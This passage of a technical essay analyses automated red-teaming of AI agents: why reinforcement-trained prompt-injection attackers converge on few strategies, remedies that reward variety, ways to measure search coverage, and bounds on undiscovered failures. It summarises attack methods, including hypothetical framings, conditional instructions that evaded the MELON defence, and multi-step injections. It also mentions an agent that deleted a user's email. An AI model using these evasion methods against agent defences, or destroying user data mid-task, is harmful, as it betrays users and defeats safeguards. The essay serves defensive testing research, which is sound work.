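The first sum is the attacker's expected success rate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker has moved from its starting behaviour. The number *β* sets the penalty for moving.

At the maximum, the attacker can't do better by shifting a little probability from one strategy to another. The benefit of a little extra probability must therefore be the same for every strategy. Differentiating the expression gives that benefit as

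*r*(*x*) − *β* log[*π*(*x*) / *π*₀(*x*)] − *β*.

Setting this equal to a constant and solving for *π*(*x*) gives

*π*(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same result.

Take *β* = 0.1 and two strategies that start out equally likely. One succeeds 90% of the time and the other 30%. After training, the odds between them are

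exp((0.9 − 0.3)/0.1) = e⁶ ≈ 403 to 1.

A strategy that succeeds 30% of the time exposes a serious weakness. But the trained attacker tries this weaker strategy only about once in 404 attempts, so a search of 100 attempts has just a 22% chance of including it.

Now add a third strategy that always works but that the attacker initially proposes only once in a million attempts. No success rate can exceed 1, and *Z* is at least 1, so training can multiply a strategy's probability by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In this example the increase is much smaller, because the 90% strategy already makes *Z* about 4,062. The third strategy's probability rises by a factor of

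e¹⁰ / 4,062 ≈ 5.4.

The best strategy of the three ends up with a probability of about five in a million.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also proves that no strategy's probability falls to zero if it started above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That is mathematically correct, but a developer who can do only a few thousand runs is unlikely to see a strategy with a probability of five in a million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to the first sum, the expected success rate, and argues that the penalty only opposes it.

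Raising *β* would preserve more variety, but designers who want strong attacks have a reason to lower it. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) describes RL-Hammer, a method for training prompt-injection attackers. Even a penalty of *β* = 0.01 made its attacks noticeably weaker, so its designers removed the penalty.

With no penalty, the factor of 22,000 no longer applies, and the optimal attacker uses the best strategy every time, however rare that strategy was at the start. But training can reinforce only strategies the attacker tries. If it writes 40,000 attacks during training and keeps choosing strategies at roughly the same rates, it has about a 4% chance of trying a one-in-a-million strategy even once.

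Search finds a rare strategy more easily if less effective attempts along the way also earn rewards. RL-Hammer's attacker initially had a 0% success rate against GPT-4o. Training it against an easier model alone did not help, but training it against both models at once raised that rate to 98%. The easier model provided enough early rewards for the attacker to learn skills that later worked on GPT-4o.

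### Attacks became less varied as they improved

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and defenders together and found that the attackers tended to settle on a narrow set of ways to frame a harmful request. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) reproduced this result with a different defender and a diversity measure chosen in advance. Tava works at Microsoft, as do Bullwinkel and colleagues, so the replication is not fully independent.

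In Tava's experiment, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A defender answered them, a classifier judged the answers, and the attacker earned a reward only when an attack succeeded. After every two updates to the attacker, the defender trained on some of the successful attacks. Each of the three runs repeated this for 12 rounds.

To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. A program converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. Tava then averaged the distance between embeddings of attacks on the same request and compared the result with the untrained attacker's average.

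By the end of the three runs, diversity had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its starting value. The share of requests for which the attacker's first attempt succeeded had risen from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%, respectively.

In two runs, diversity rose before it fell, reaching as much as 1.66 times its starting value. A developer who checked only after the first few updates could have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied.

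The attacker's successes also became concentrated in one kind of attack. Requests framed as fiction, thought experiments or other hypotheticals rose from 14.4% of successful attacks early in training to 63.2% late in training. This share varied considerably between runs. At the last update, it was 79% in one run and 32% in another, where hypothetical framing was one of several leading kinds of attack.

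Diversity fell partly because the attacks got longer, and longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, diversity fell to about 0.7 instead of 0.6. Tava also stopped the experiment early, after seeing diversity fall below the chosen threshold of 0.75, which could make the result look more certain than it is.

The experiment included no attacker trained on a different reward or against an unchanging defender, so it shows that narrowing happened but not what caused it. The derivation gives good reason to suspect the reward. With Tava's setting of *β* = 0.005, the two example strategies would end at odds of e¹²⁰ to 1. The attackers were probably still far from that extreme after 24 updates, so longer training might have narrowed them further.

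A defender trained against a narrow range of attacks may also fail to resist other kinds. The strongest defender that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained gave harmful answers to 4.7% of prompts on one standard test, compared with 18.8% before training. On a set of published jailbreaks in a different style, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suggest that the defender still did poorly on these jailbreaks because it had trained against too few kinds of attack, but they did not test this explanation.

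### More attacks and a weaker defence

Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested more directly whether a larger collection of attacks gives a better defence (described in Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). They ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 agent tasks. They then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks and tested both versions with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

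| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks broken, of 560 | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, under the worst attack | 47.5% | 27.5% |

PISmith would score higher on either of the usual measures because it broke twice as many tasks and collected two thirds more attacks. However, the model trained on those attacks was easier to hijack.

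The last row of the table covers only 40 tasks, so its percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks. If the two versions were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one comparison in ten. The same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four setups, so chance is a less likely explanation. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken the original model on them, so neither percentage estimates how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

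The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. A tool that finds a trick that works tends to reuse it across tasks, and a model that trains on thousands of versions of that trick learns to resist little else. By their measure, both tools were producing few new kinds of attack from early in training. Since RL-Hammer also repeated itself, repetition alone may not explain why its attacks produced the better defence.

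Damianakis and Psounis cite two other cases in which narrow training made a model worse at something outside that training. In one experiment, researchers added attacks to a model's training, most of which followed two templates. An unfamiliar family of attacks then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. In the other case, Anthropic found that when early versions of one of its models learned to recognise instructions planted in tool results, they became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted.

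### Rewarding variety

If a reward for success makes attacks less varied, an obvious remedy is to reward variety as well. This loss of variety has been known for years. *DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that some early trained attackers had come to produce nearly the same attack every time.

RL-Hammer tried this remedy by giving the attacker an extra reward for attacks that differed from one another, using several measures of similarity. When the measure compared wording, the attacker changed capital letters and substituted words. The similarity score fell from 0.56 to 0.02, and the attacks still succeeded every time. When the measure compared embeddings, the attacker put irrelevant questions in front of the same basic attack. The attacks scored as highly varied, but people who read them often saw the same underlying strategy.

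Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried two methods that make a model's word choices less predictable. One increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. They conclude that a useful reward has to measure differences in strategy.

PIPETTE, built by the researchers who compared PISmith with RL-Hammer, does this by sorting successful attacks by technique. The attacker earns an extra reward when it succeeds with a technique it has not used before. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Against the trained agent, attackers that revised their attacks over about 250 tries broke at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. This result reflects both changes, so it does not show how much the reward for new techniques contributed.

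*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) first uses a language model to propose many different attack goals, which the model doesn't need to be good at achieving. It then uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve each goal, while also rewarding it for using a different style from its earlier attempts. This made the attacks more diverse with little loss of success.

Another method is to reduce the reward for strategies the attacker already uses often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. At the optimum, outcomes then occur in proportion to their rewards, so the attacker would use the strategy that succeeds 90% of the time 3 times as often as the one that succeeds 30% of the time, instead of 403 times as often. To use this for attacks, a designer would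 first have to decide which texts count as the same strategy. Otherwise, the attacker could again earn rewards by rewording the same attack.

Quality-diversity search avoids direct competition between different kinds of attack. *T-MAP* (2026) describes a version for agents that keeps a grid, with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. Each cell stores the best attack of its kind found so far and the agent's trajectory, and a new attack can replace only the one in its own cell. In the earlier example, the strategy that succeeds 30% of the time would survive as long as the 90% strategy belonged in a different cell.

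The grid also limits which attacks the search can keep. T-MAP takes its harms and styles from earlier work, so it has no cell for a style that nobody had listed. If the search found an attack in a new style, it would have to file it under an existing one and might discard it in favour of a familiar attack that was more successful. The attacks used to fill the grid can also come from earlier work. *DiveR-CT* notes that an earlier quality-diversity search needed a collection of human-written attacks before it could start.

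With these remedies, an attacker explores unfamiliar methods and so fails more often, as ASPIRE did when it used only its Explore expert. A developer who judges a search by its success rate will therefore tend to remove the variety that the remedies added.

### How new does a new attack have to be?

One objection is that attackers rarely invent entirely new techniques. If most new attacks combine known techniques, a search that freely combines those techniques should find most of the attacks that matter.

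Some evidence supports this view. Damianakis and Psounis cite an analysis of prompt-injection templates in which the median template combined three known techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced people attacking safeguards in real use. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise text, and some combined several strategies. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* also used existing ideas and still defeated most of the defences.

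Known skills may also help defenders. Damianakis and Psounis cite jailbreak research in which models resisted unseen attacks better when their training covered more skills, even with the same amount of training.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers classify attacks using lists of known techniques. Tava's labelling program could place each attack in one of seven known families or call it "Other". An attack only had to loosely resemble a family's description to qualify, and the program placed every successful attack in one of the seven. Such a program could easily label a new technique as an old one.

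Trained attackers can also find attacks that differ from their examples. RL-Hammer learned without earlier attacks to imitate, and its designers describe some of its tactics as surprisingly creative. Separate training runs sometimes produced different strategies, so repeating the training may be a simple way to find more of them.

Nasr and colleagues tested evolutionary search against MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls from the two runs. The search had no information about how the defence worked, but it succeeded in 76% of cases by finding attacks that affected only the original run. When the researchers added a description of MELON, the search found instructions that applied only under certain conditions, and success rose to 95%.

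Training can also transfer to new goals and targets. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker on one set of harmful goals and found that it also improved on goals outside that set. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-4.1, and it achieved between 82% and 93% of its harmful goals against three other models. Their attackers transferred well even though training had narrowed the range of attacks they used, so an attacker that works on many models doesn't necessarily use many methods.

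People still found attacks that automated search missed. On selected scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is therefore between one search method and the combined ideas of hundreds of people. GPT-Red has since outperformed people, but only within predefined scenarios.

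### Known steps in unknown combinations

A search that recombines known attacks seems well suited to finding compound failures. Every step in the patch example is familiar, so the search only needs to find the right combination.

That can be hard if only a complete failure earns a reward. Suppose a failure requires a planted email, a planted calendar entry and a permission that an earlier task loosened. If the attacker includes each of these independently in one attempt out of 100, it includes all three in

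(1/100)³ = one attempt in a million.

This combination is the rare strategy from the derivation, and training on success alone would raise its probability only slightly in that example. The planted email gets no reward without the other two conditions, so training does not reinforce it, while any simple attack that works is rewarded from the start. Training may therefore move even an attacker that can perform every necessary step away from the combination.

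Rewarding partial progress helps here, as it does in greybox fuzzing. For example, a quality-diversity search could use the tool-call sequences that guide VeriGrey as the cells of its grid. But attackers might learn to exploit this reward too, for instance by getting the agent to read an irrelevant file, much as RL-Hammer's attacker added irrelevant questions.

The steps also have to fit together. *Conartist* (2026) reports that StepJack, an existing multi-step attack on agents that operate a computer, succeeded in only 3.47% of tests overall against an agent running GPT-5.4. The paper also reports that getting an agent to deviate early in a task rarely leads to a successful attack, because later steps that don't fit the user's task are likely to be blocked. Mao and colleagues also had mixed results when they tried to combine linked weaknesses.

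Many adaptive tests do not cover such combinations. Gray Swan's tests of the Beam model used only goals the agent could achieve in a single turn, and Tava studied single prompts to a chat model. Tava's figures therefore show how the wording of attacks became less varied, but not how quickly an attacker would narrow the range of tool-call sequences it tries to produce, which matters more for compound failures.

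A search that recombines known attack steps can miss a failure when one of the necessary conditions isn't an attack step. When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email, one of those conditions was the size of the inbox. A search could combine every known prompt injection technique without varying inbox size. A new harness feature can create the same problem, because no past attack will have used it.

A developer can widen the search by varying the attacks together with ordinary conditions, such as conversation length, the contents of memory and permissions left over from earlier tasks. Varying the size of the inbox might well have revealed OpenClaw's failure before the agent deleted any real email, but somebody would first have had to realise that it could matter.

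## How can the coverage of a search be measured?

Coverage is the fraction of items on some list that a search has reached. A figure of 90% means little unless we know what is on the list.

Software testers usually measure coverage by counting the lines or branches of code that their tests run. Huo and colleagues note that agents have no widely accepted equivalent, so developers rely on judgements that differ between projects, such as how many trajectories to sample. Coverage of an agent could be measured as a share of four main things: the parts of the system, such as tools and code branches; the sequences and states the agent can go through; attack techniques; or harmful consequences. The same search can score near 100% on one of these measures and near zero on another.

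### Forty runs of an agent with ten tools

Suppose an agent has 10 tools, and a search runs it 40 times with four tool calls in each run. Those 160 calls can easily include every tool. Each run also contains three pairs of consecutive calls and two triples, which limits what the search can cover:

| Denominator | Number of items | Most that 40 runs can cover |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tools | 10 | 100% |
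| Ordered pairs of consecutive calls | 100 | 100% |
| Ordered triples of consecutive calls | 1,000 | 8% |
| Whole sequences of four calls | 10,000 | 0.4% |

In the patch example, the harm comes from a triple in which the agent downloads a file, saves it and runs it. A search could use all ten tools and every pair of them and still miss at least 920 of the 1,000 triples.

Coverage also depends on whether the three calls in a triple must be consecutive. If other calls may come between them, a run of four calls contains four triples instead of two, and the most that 40 runs can cover rises to 16%. This looser definition suits compound failures better because their steps need not be adjacent. For example, an agent might read some other file between saving the script and running it.

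Many of the 1,000 triples make no sense. Removing them would give a fairer percentage, but someone has to decide which ones to remove. ChainFuzzer leaves that decision to a language model. If the model wrongly discards a dangerous chain, the chain disappears from both the search and the denominator, which raises the coverage figure.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Combinatorial testing is an established way to test interactions between conditions without trying every combination of them all. The tester lists the conditions that might matter and chooses a number *t*. The tests must then include every possible combination of settings for every group of *t* conditions.

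A search might vary ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the inbox is large, whether the agent has old notes in memory, and whether an earlier task loosened a permission. These conditions can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. They form 120 groups of three, and each group can be set in eight ways, so covering all triples means covering 960 settings, which thirteen well-chosen tests can do.

This takes so few tests because each one sets all ten conditions, so it covers 120 triples at once. A run of four tool calls covers only two consecutive triples. Combinations of conditions are much easier to cover than sequences of actions, at least when the tester can set the conditions directly.

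The case for testing only small groups of conditions comes from data on ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compared fault reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. A single condition triggered 29% to 68% of the faults, depending on the system. Two or fewer conditions triggered 70% to 97%, three or fewer triggered 89% to 99%, and no fault needed more than six.

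If agents were similar, a search that covered all triples of conditions would trigger most failures. That may be too optimistic, because faults that need many conditions are harder to find, so fewer of them end up in fault reports. Also, a program usually does the same thing each time under the same conditions, but an agent may not. Repeating each of the 13 tests 59 times, to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that occurs in one run in twenty, takes 767 runs.

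The method also covers only conditions on the tester's list. If the list omits inbox size, all 13 tests could use a small inbox and still achieve full coverage.

### AgentAssay's five measures

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, combines several denominators in one score. AgentAssay is a tool for checking whether a change to an agent has made it worse. It measures:

- Tool coverage, the share of available tools that the agent called at least once.
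- Decision-path coverage, the number of distinct sequences of actions and tool calls seen, divided by an estimate of how many are possible.
- State coverage, 1 − e^(−*n*/*λ*), where *n* is the number of distinct states seen and *λ* is the number expected for that type of agent. A state includes the agent's place in its workflow and a summary of its history.
- Boundary coverage, the share of limits on tool inputs, such as an empty list or a very long string, that at least one run came close to.
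- Model coverage, the share of the language models the agent is meant to support that the tester tried.

Nobody can list every state of an agent that works in ordinary language, so state coverage is not quite a fraction of the total. A search that finds exactly the expected number of states, *λ*, scores 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. If the tester halves *λ*, the same search scores about 86%.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures:

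(*C*₁ × *C*₂ × *C*₃ × *C*₄ × *C*₅)^(1/5).

Bhardwaj chose this over an ordinary average because it penalises imbalance. If any measure is zero, so is the overall score.

Suppose a search scores 1.0 for tools, 0.2 for paths, 0.63 for states and 0.5 for boundaries, and tests one of the four models the agent is meant to support. Its model coverage is 0.25, and its overall score is 0.44. If the developer then decides to support only the tested model, model coverage rises to 1.0 and the overall score to 0.58 with no new runs. This may be legitimate, since the developer now promises less, but a reader who saw only the two overall scores would think the testing had improved.

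The five separate measures are more useful than a single score for finding compound failures, because a single score doesn't show which items the search missed. But none of the five counts attacks or harms, so a search could do well on all of them without planting one hostile instruction. Bhardwaj also acknowledges that tool coverage gives a tool called once with a trivial input the same credit as a tool tested in many ways.

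### Untested decisions in real harnesses

Code branches are easier to list than an agent's states, but many branches have little to do with the model's choices. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures coverage only over the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and decides whether to run it.

In the ten popular open-source agents examined, model-dependent code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches, so it contains more decisions per line than the rest of the code. On average, the developers' own tests ran 44% of these lines and 41% of these branches. Branch coverage ranged from 7% in RD-Agent, which automates research and development, to 83% in the coding agent Kimi Code.

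Xiong and colleagues then took a random sample of 700 decision points from this code. The tests exercised every outcome at 25.57% of them, some outcomes at 24.57%, and none at 49.86%. Some kinds of decision were much better tested than others:

| What the decision involves | Decision points with every outcome tested |
|---|---:|
| Whether a policy allows an action | 50.00% |
| Handling tool calls | 38.18% |
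| Comparing a size or number with a limit | 18.69% |
| Handling results returned by tools | 18.39% |
| Recovering from errors | 17.65% |
| Coordinating the agent's work | 14.29% |

The rows overlap because they come from two separate classifications of the same 700 points. The first row covers only 30 points. The pattern still makes sense, because a tool call has a fixed format, so a developer can easily write several test versions of it. Decisions about coordination or error recovery often depend on earlier events in the run, which are harder to reproduce.

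Compound failures also depend on what happened earlier, so developers seem to test least the parts of the harness most likely to be involved in them. The check that triggers compaction when a conversation gets too long presumably belongs in the third row. Testing OpenClaw on a small inbox would exercise only one outcome of such a check.

These figures are for tests that developers wrote, mostly with scripted stand-ins for the model, so they do not show how much of the code an automated search would reach. A developer could fairly easily measure a search's coverage of the same branches. This would provide only modest information, such as whether the search had ever triggered compaction or an error handler.

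### Which attack techniques worked

A search cannot list every possible input when attacks are written in ordinary language. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate in *SoK* that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, the units in which models read text. They propose counting the ways of constructing an attack instead.

The PIAtlas taxonomy divides prompt injections into six classes according to what the attacker changes: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a defence can read it, the reason to comply, the situation the model is asked to imagine, or the form of the response. These classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. An attack's topic and intended harm do not affect its place in the taxonomy, so rewording the same trick does not increase coverage.

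By this measure, the benchmarks that researchers usually use to evaluate agent defences look narrow, because they cover only two to four of the six classes. In a public competition against a live email defence, attackers made more use of the kinds of construction that these benchmarks neglect.

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, a search that uses PIAtlas as a checklist. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection for every sub-technique. The search then reworks the ones that fail, using a judge's explanation of why. They compared this search with a simpler strategy that takes one strong attack from the benchmark, called the seed, and keeps rewriting it. Both strategies attacked AgentDojo agents running Qwen3.6-35B, with up to 529 attempts per scenario.

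| Strategy | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rewriting the seed | 67.0% | 20 |
| Sweeping the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |

Rewriting the seed found all 20 of its techniques within the first 100 attempts per scenario. The remaining 429 attempts broke more scenarios but found no new technique. The sweep had found 24 techniques by attempt 100 and kept finding more. A developer who wants to know whether an attacker can break the agent would choose to rewrite the seed, while one who needs varied attacks to train a defence would have reason to prefer the sweep.

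The sweep uses the same taxonomy that measures its success, which could bias the comparison in its favour. To check for this, Damianakis and Psounis had a separate model label each successful attack from its text alone, without seeing the search's target technique. When they compared equal numbers of successes, the sweep still covered the most techniques, averaging 22.9 against 20.4 for the best of three rival attackers. An embedding-based measure, which does not use the taxonomy, gave a less clear result. The sweep's attacks were the most varied on the scenarios that the seed could not break, but across all scenarios one rival matched or beat it.

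A technique counts here only if an attack using it succeeded, which makes the figure hard to interpret when the agent is robust. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the same sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios and covered nine techniques. The count was lower because there were fewer scenarios, the labelling rule was stricter, and the model resisted most of the attacks, not because the search was less thorough. A developer therefore also needs to know how many techniques the search tried and how thoroughly it tried each one.

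The labels can also overstate coverage. If an attack combines five techniques and succeeds, all five count as covered, even if only one of them caused the success. Damianakis and Psounis point out that when there are few successes, this favours attackers that combine techniques.

### Covered, but not tested hard

Trying a technique once is weak evidence that it doesn't work. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which an agent withstands the best available attacker restricted to class *c*. If the agent must resist every class, its robustness is at most the lowest of these values. A test that uses only some classes, *S*, measures

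min over *S* of *R*(*c*) ≥ min over all classes of *R*(*c*).

The test overstates robustness whenever it leaves out the weakest class.

Allowing an attacker to use every technique does not guarantee that it will search each one well. In the test of Gemini 3.8 Flash that Damianakis and Psounis cite from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), an unrestricted attacker did worse than an attacker restricted to one technique. Both could use that technique, so a list of permitted techniques would have shown no gap. To reveal it, the developer would have to record the number of attempts and the success rate for each technique.

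Real attacks usually combine several techniques, but combinations take many more attempts to cover. In AutoPI, each injection was meant to use one sub-technique, and Damianakis and Psounis left deliberate combinations to later work. AutoPI's version of the taxonomy has 132 sub-techniques, which gives 8,646 possible pairs and 374,660 possible triples. A sweep of all pairs would take about 65 times as many attempts as a sweep of single sub-techniques, not counting attempts to rework failures.

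Even testing every triple of techniques would combine them only within one planted text. By design, PIAtlas leaves out where the text appears, what harm it is meant to cause and how an attack unfolds over several turns. If a failure needs both a planted email and a planted calendar entry, the taxonomy can be used to classify each text but has no item for the pair. A search could therefore cover every technique without ever testing two entry points together.

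### Counting consequences

Developers ultimately care about harm, so it seems natural to list harmful consequences and count how many the search brought about. Many researchers already do this without calling it coverage. For example, when a search breaks 67.0% of AgentDojo's scenarios, the denominator is the list of scenarios, each of which pairs a user task with a harmful goal.

Some items on such a list may be out of reach for any attacker, because an agent that can't complete a harmful task when its own user asks will rarely complete it for an attacker. Damianakis and Psounis therefore gave the agent each harmful task directly, up to 50 times, and treated the share of tasks it completed at least once as a rough ceiling on attack success. Without such a ceiling, a reader may mistake an agent's inability to do a task for resistance to attack.

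Measuring coverage against a list of consequences also treats a harm as fully covered once the search finds one route to it. Suppose an agent can leak a private file through email, a web request or a calendar invitation. A search that finds only the email route counts as covering the leak, even though it missed the other two. ASPIRE avoids this by counting each combination of consequence, injection method and environment separately, but it has no total to divide by, so it cannot give the fraction covered.

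The defence that looks best can depend on which items are counted. Damianakis and Psounis report ASPIRE's results for MELON, for PI-Guard, which tries to detect planted instructions, and for Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text. PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate the most, so a developer who tracked only that rate would choose it. But MELON removed the most vulnerabilities, 18.8%, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard and 7.3% for Spotlighting. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

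### Does higher coverage find more faults?

A test can't catch a fault in code it never runs, so very low coverage is a bad sign. But software researchers have argued for years about whether higher coverage is a good sign.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs. Sets with higher coverage caught more artificial faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate. Much of the apparent benefit of coverage therefore came from running more tests.

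Results for fuzzers are more favourable. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) found a very strong correlation between the coverage a fuzzer achieved and the number of bugs it found, but the fuzzer with the best coverage was often not the one that found the most bugs. Coverage seems reasonable for judging whether a search is making progress, but less reliable for choosing between two searches.

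Bhardwaj claims a similar relationship for agents. If one set of tests scores at least as high as another on all five of AgentAssay's measures, it should find at least as many faults on average, under "mild regularity conditions on the fault distribution". For compound failures, the claim depends heavily on those conditions. One search could cover 80 triples of tool calls and miss the only dangerous one, while another covers ten triples and includes it. We should expect the first search to do better only if we have no reason to think that the dangerous triple is among the second search's ten.

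The data from Xiong and colleagues allow a rough check. They planted small artificial faults in the model-dependent code of the ten agents and counted how many the developers' tests caught. The agents rank in almost the same order by branch coverage as by share of faults caught, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Part of this correlation is automatic, because tests can't catch faults in code they don't run. The comparison also doesn't control for the number or quality of the tests.

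Agents with similar coverage could differ in how many faults their tests caught. OpenHands had slightly higher branch coverage than OpenClaw (53% against 51%), but its tests caught 42% of the planted faults, while OpenClaw's caught 53%. Across all ten agents, the tests caught an average of 33.60% of the faults, never ran another 38.36%, and ran a further 25.92% without detecting them. More coverage would not have helped with that last group, because the tests had already reached those faults but lacked oracles good enough to detect them.

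Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for this code. It gives the model details of how the harness's components fit together, so that the tests set up realistic situations. HarnessTester added 85% more branch coverage than the strongest of four general-purpose test generators. Its tests caught only 43 of 250 bugs from the agents' past, but those of the best general-purpose generator caught 2. HarnessTester's advantage was therefore much larger in bugs caught than in coverage, so the realistic situations probably did more than help the tests reach new branches.

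All of these faults were mistakes in code, so the results apply only partly to compound failures. A harness can work exactly as written and still let an agent run a stranger's script. The evidence is thinner for attack techniques. Damianakis and Psounis expect wider coverage to produce better training data for defences, but they did not test this by training a defence on AutoPI's attacks.

Low coverage is therefore more informative than high coverage, because it shows the developer what to try next, such as triggering compaction or planting text in two places. Full coverage shows only that the search has reached everything on the list.

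### What is missing from every list

The denominator changes as people learn more. The sweep made 31 of 34 techniques work, which is 91%. If researchers added ten techniques to the taxonomy, the figure would fall to 31 of 44, or 70%, even though the search and the agent had not changed and the new techniques had been possible all along. Damianakis and Psounis call the completeness of their six classes a falsifiable hypothesis and set criteria for adding or removing a class.

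A hypothesis like this is hard to test because a search that generates its attacks from the taxonomy will mostly produce attacks that fit it, and a labelling program like Tava's may assign the rest to familiar classes. The best test would use an attack from outside the search, such as one from a competition or a real incident, and a labeller who is willing to answer "none of these".

According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards its attacker for finding new manipulation techniques, which may well extend the list of techniques. But a search can also miss failures that involve no attacker. Summer Yue's trial on a small inbox may have used every mail tool that the later run used, perhaps even in the same order, so measuring coverage by tools or their order might not distinguish the two runs. AgentAssay's boundary coverage could also miss the difference, because it is based on the inputs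 to each tool, and the number of messages in the inbox need not be one of those inputs.

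## How much remains unfound when a search stops?

Coverage does not show how many failures a search has missed, but a developer can estimate the number from the runs without a failure, from the behaviours that appeared only once, or by comparing the search with a second search or a set of planted failures. These estimates all rely on assumptions that a search for compound failures can easily break.

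### No failures in 3,000 runs

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all go well is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*),

which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in *n* runs can therefore put a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about

3/*n*.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate is 0.1%. An agent that failed more often than that would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. The true rate may be zero, but the result is also compatible with 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take three million clean runs, or almost six years on one computer at a minute per run.

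The bound assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only a share *s* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*sn*). With the judge in the earlier example, which detected 72.9% of three-step failures, the bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.14%.

The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. If a tester runs each of 30 tasks 100 times and the failure depends entirely on the task, those 3,000 runs cover only 30 cases, and up to about 10% of tasks could still be dangerous.

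### Conditions that rarely meet

Now suppose that a failure needs three conditions, each present in 5% of runs and independent of the others. They all occur together in

0.05³ = 1/8,000

of runs. The chance that 3,000 runs never include the combination is

(1 − 1/8,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 69%.

If the combination always causes harm, a million uses would produce about 125 failures. The tester would need about 24,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

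Setting some of the conditions deliberately helps. If one of them is a large inbox and every test uses one, the other two conditions occur together in one run out of 400. The chance that 3,000 runs miss the failure then drops from 69% to about 0.05%.

Such a test also gives a tighter bound on failures that need a large inbox. If all 3,000 runs are clean, these failures occur in at most 0.1% of runs with a large inbox, or 0.005% of all runs. To calculate the second figure, the tester has to know how common large inboxes are in real use. The result gives no bound on failures that need a small inbox.

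The conditions, like the steps of an attack path, may not be independent. The failure rate could be anywhere from zero, if the three never all occur together, to 5%, if they always do. At 5%, 3,000 runs would produce about 150 failures.

### Behaviours seen only once

The 3/*n* bound uses only the fact that no run failed. The Good-Turing estimate uses more of what happened in the runs. It estimates the discovery probability, the chance that the next run will show a kind of behaviour not yet seen, as

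*f*₁/*n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of behaviours that appeared exactly once.

This works because any run could have come last, and it would then have shown something new only if no other run showed the same behaviour. If 40 of 1,000 runs each showed a sequence of tool calls that no other run showed, the next run has about a 4% chance of showing a new sequence.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) takes the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed and applies them to software testing. A test input corresponds to an animal caught in a survey, and a kind of program behaviour to a species. If many species have turned up only once, the survey has probably missed others.

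Böhme ran AFL, a popular greybox fuzzer, on an image-processing library. A species was a path through the code, together with whether the program crashed. No input crashed it, but the rate of new paths changed considerably:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Estimated inputs per new path |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 142,000 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 1.3 million |

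A first crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one is at most the chance that it reveals a new species. After 12 hours, that bound is about seven in a million. Böhme notes that all such claims apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations. Similarly, if a search for agent failures edits only web pages, its discovery probability doesn't cover failures caused by planted calendar entries.

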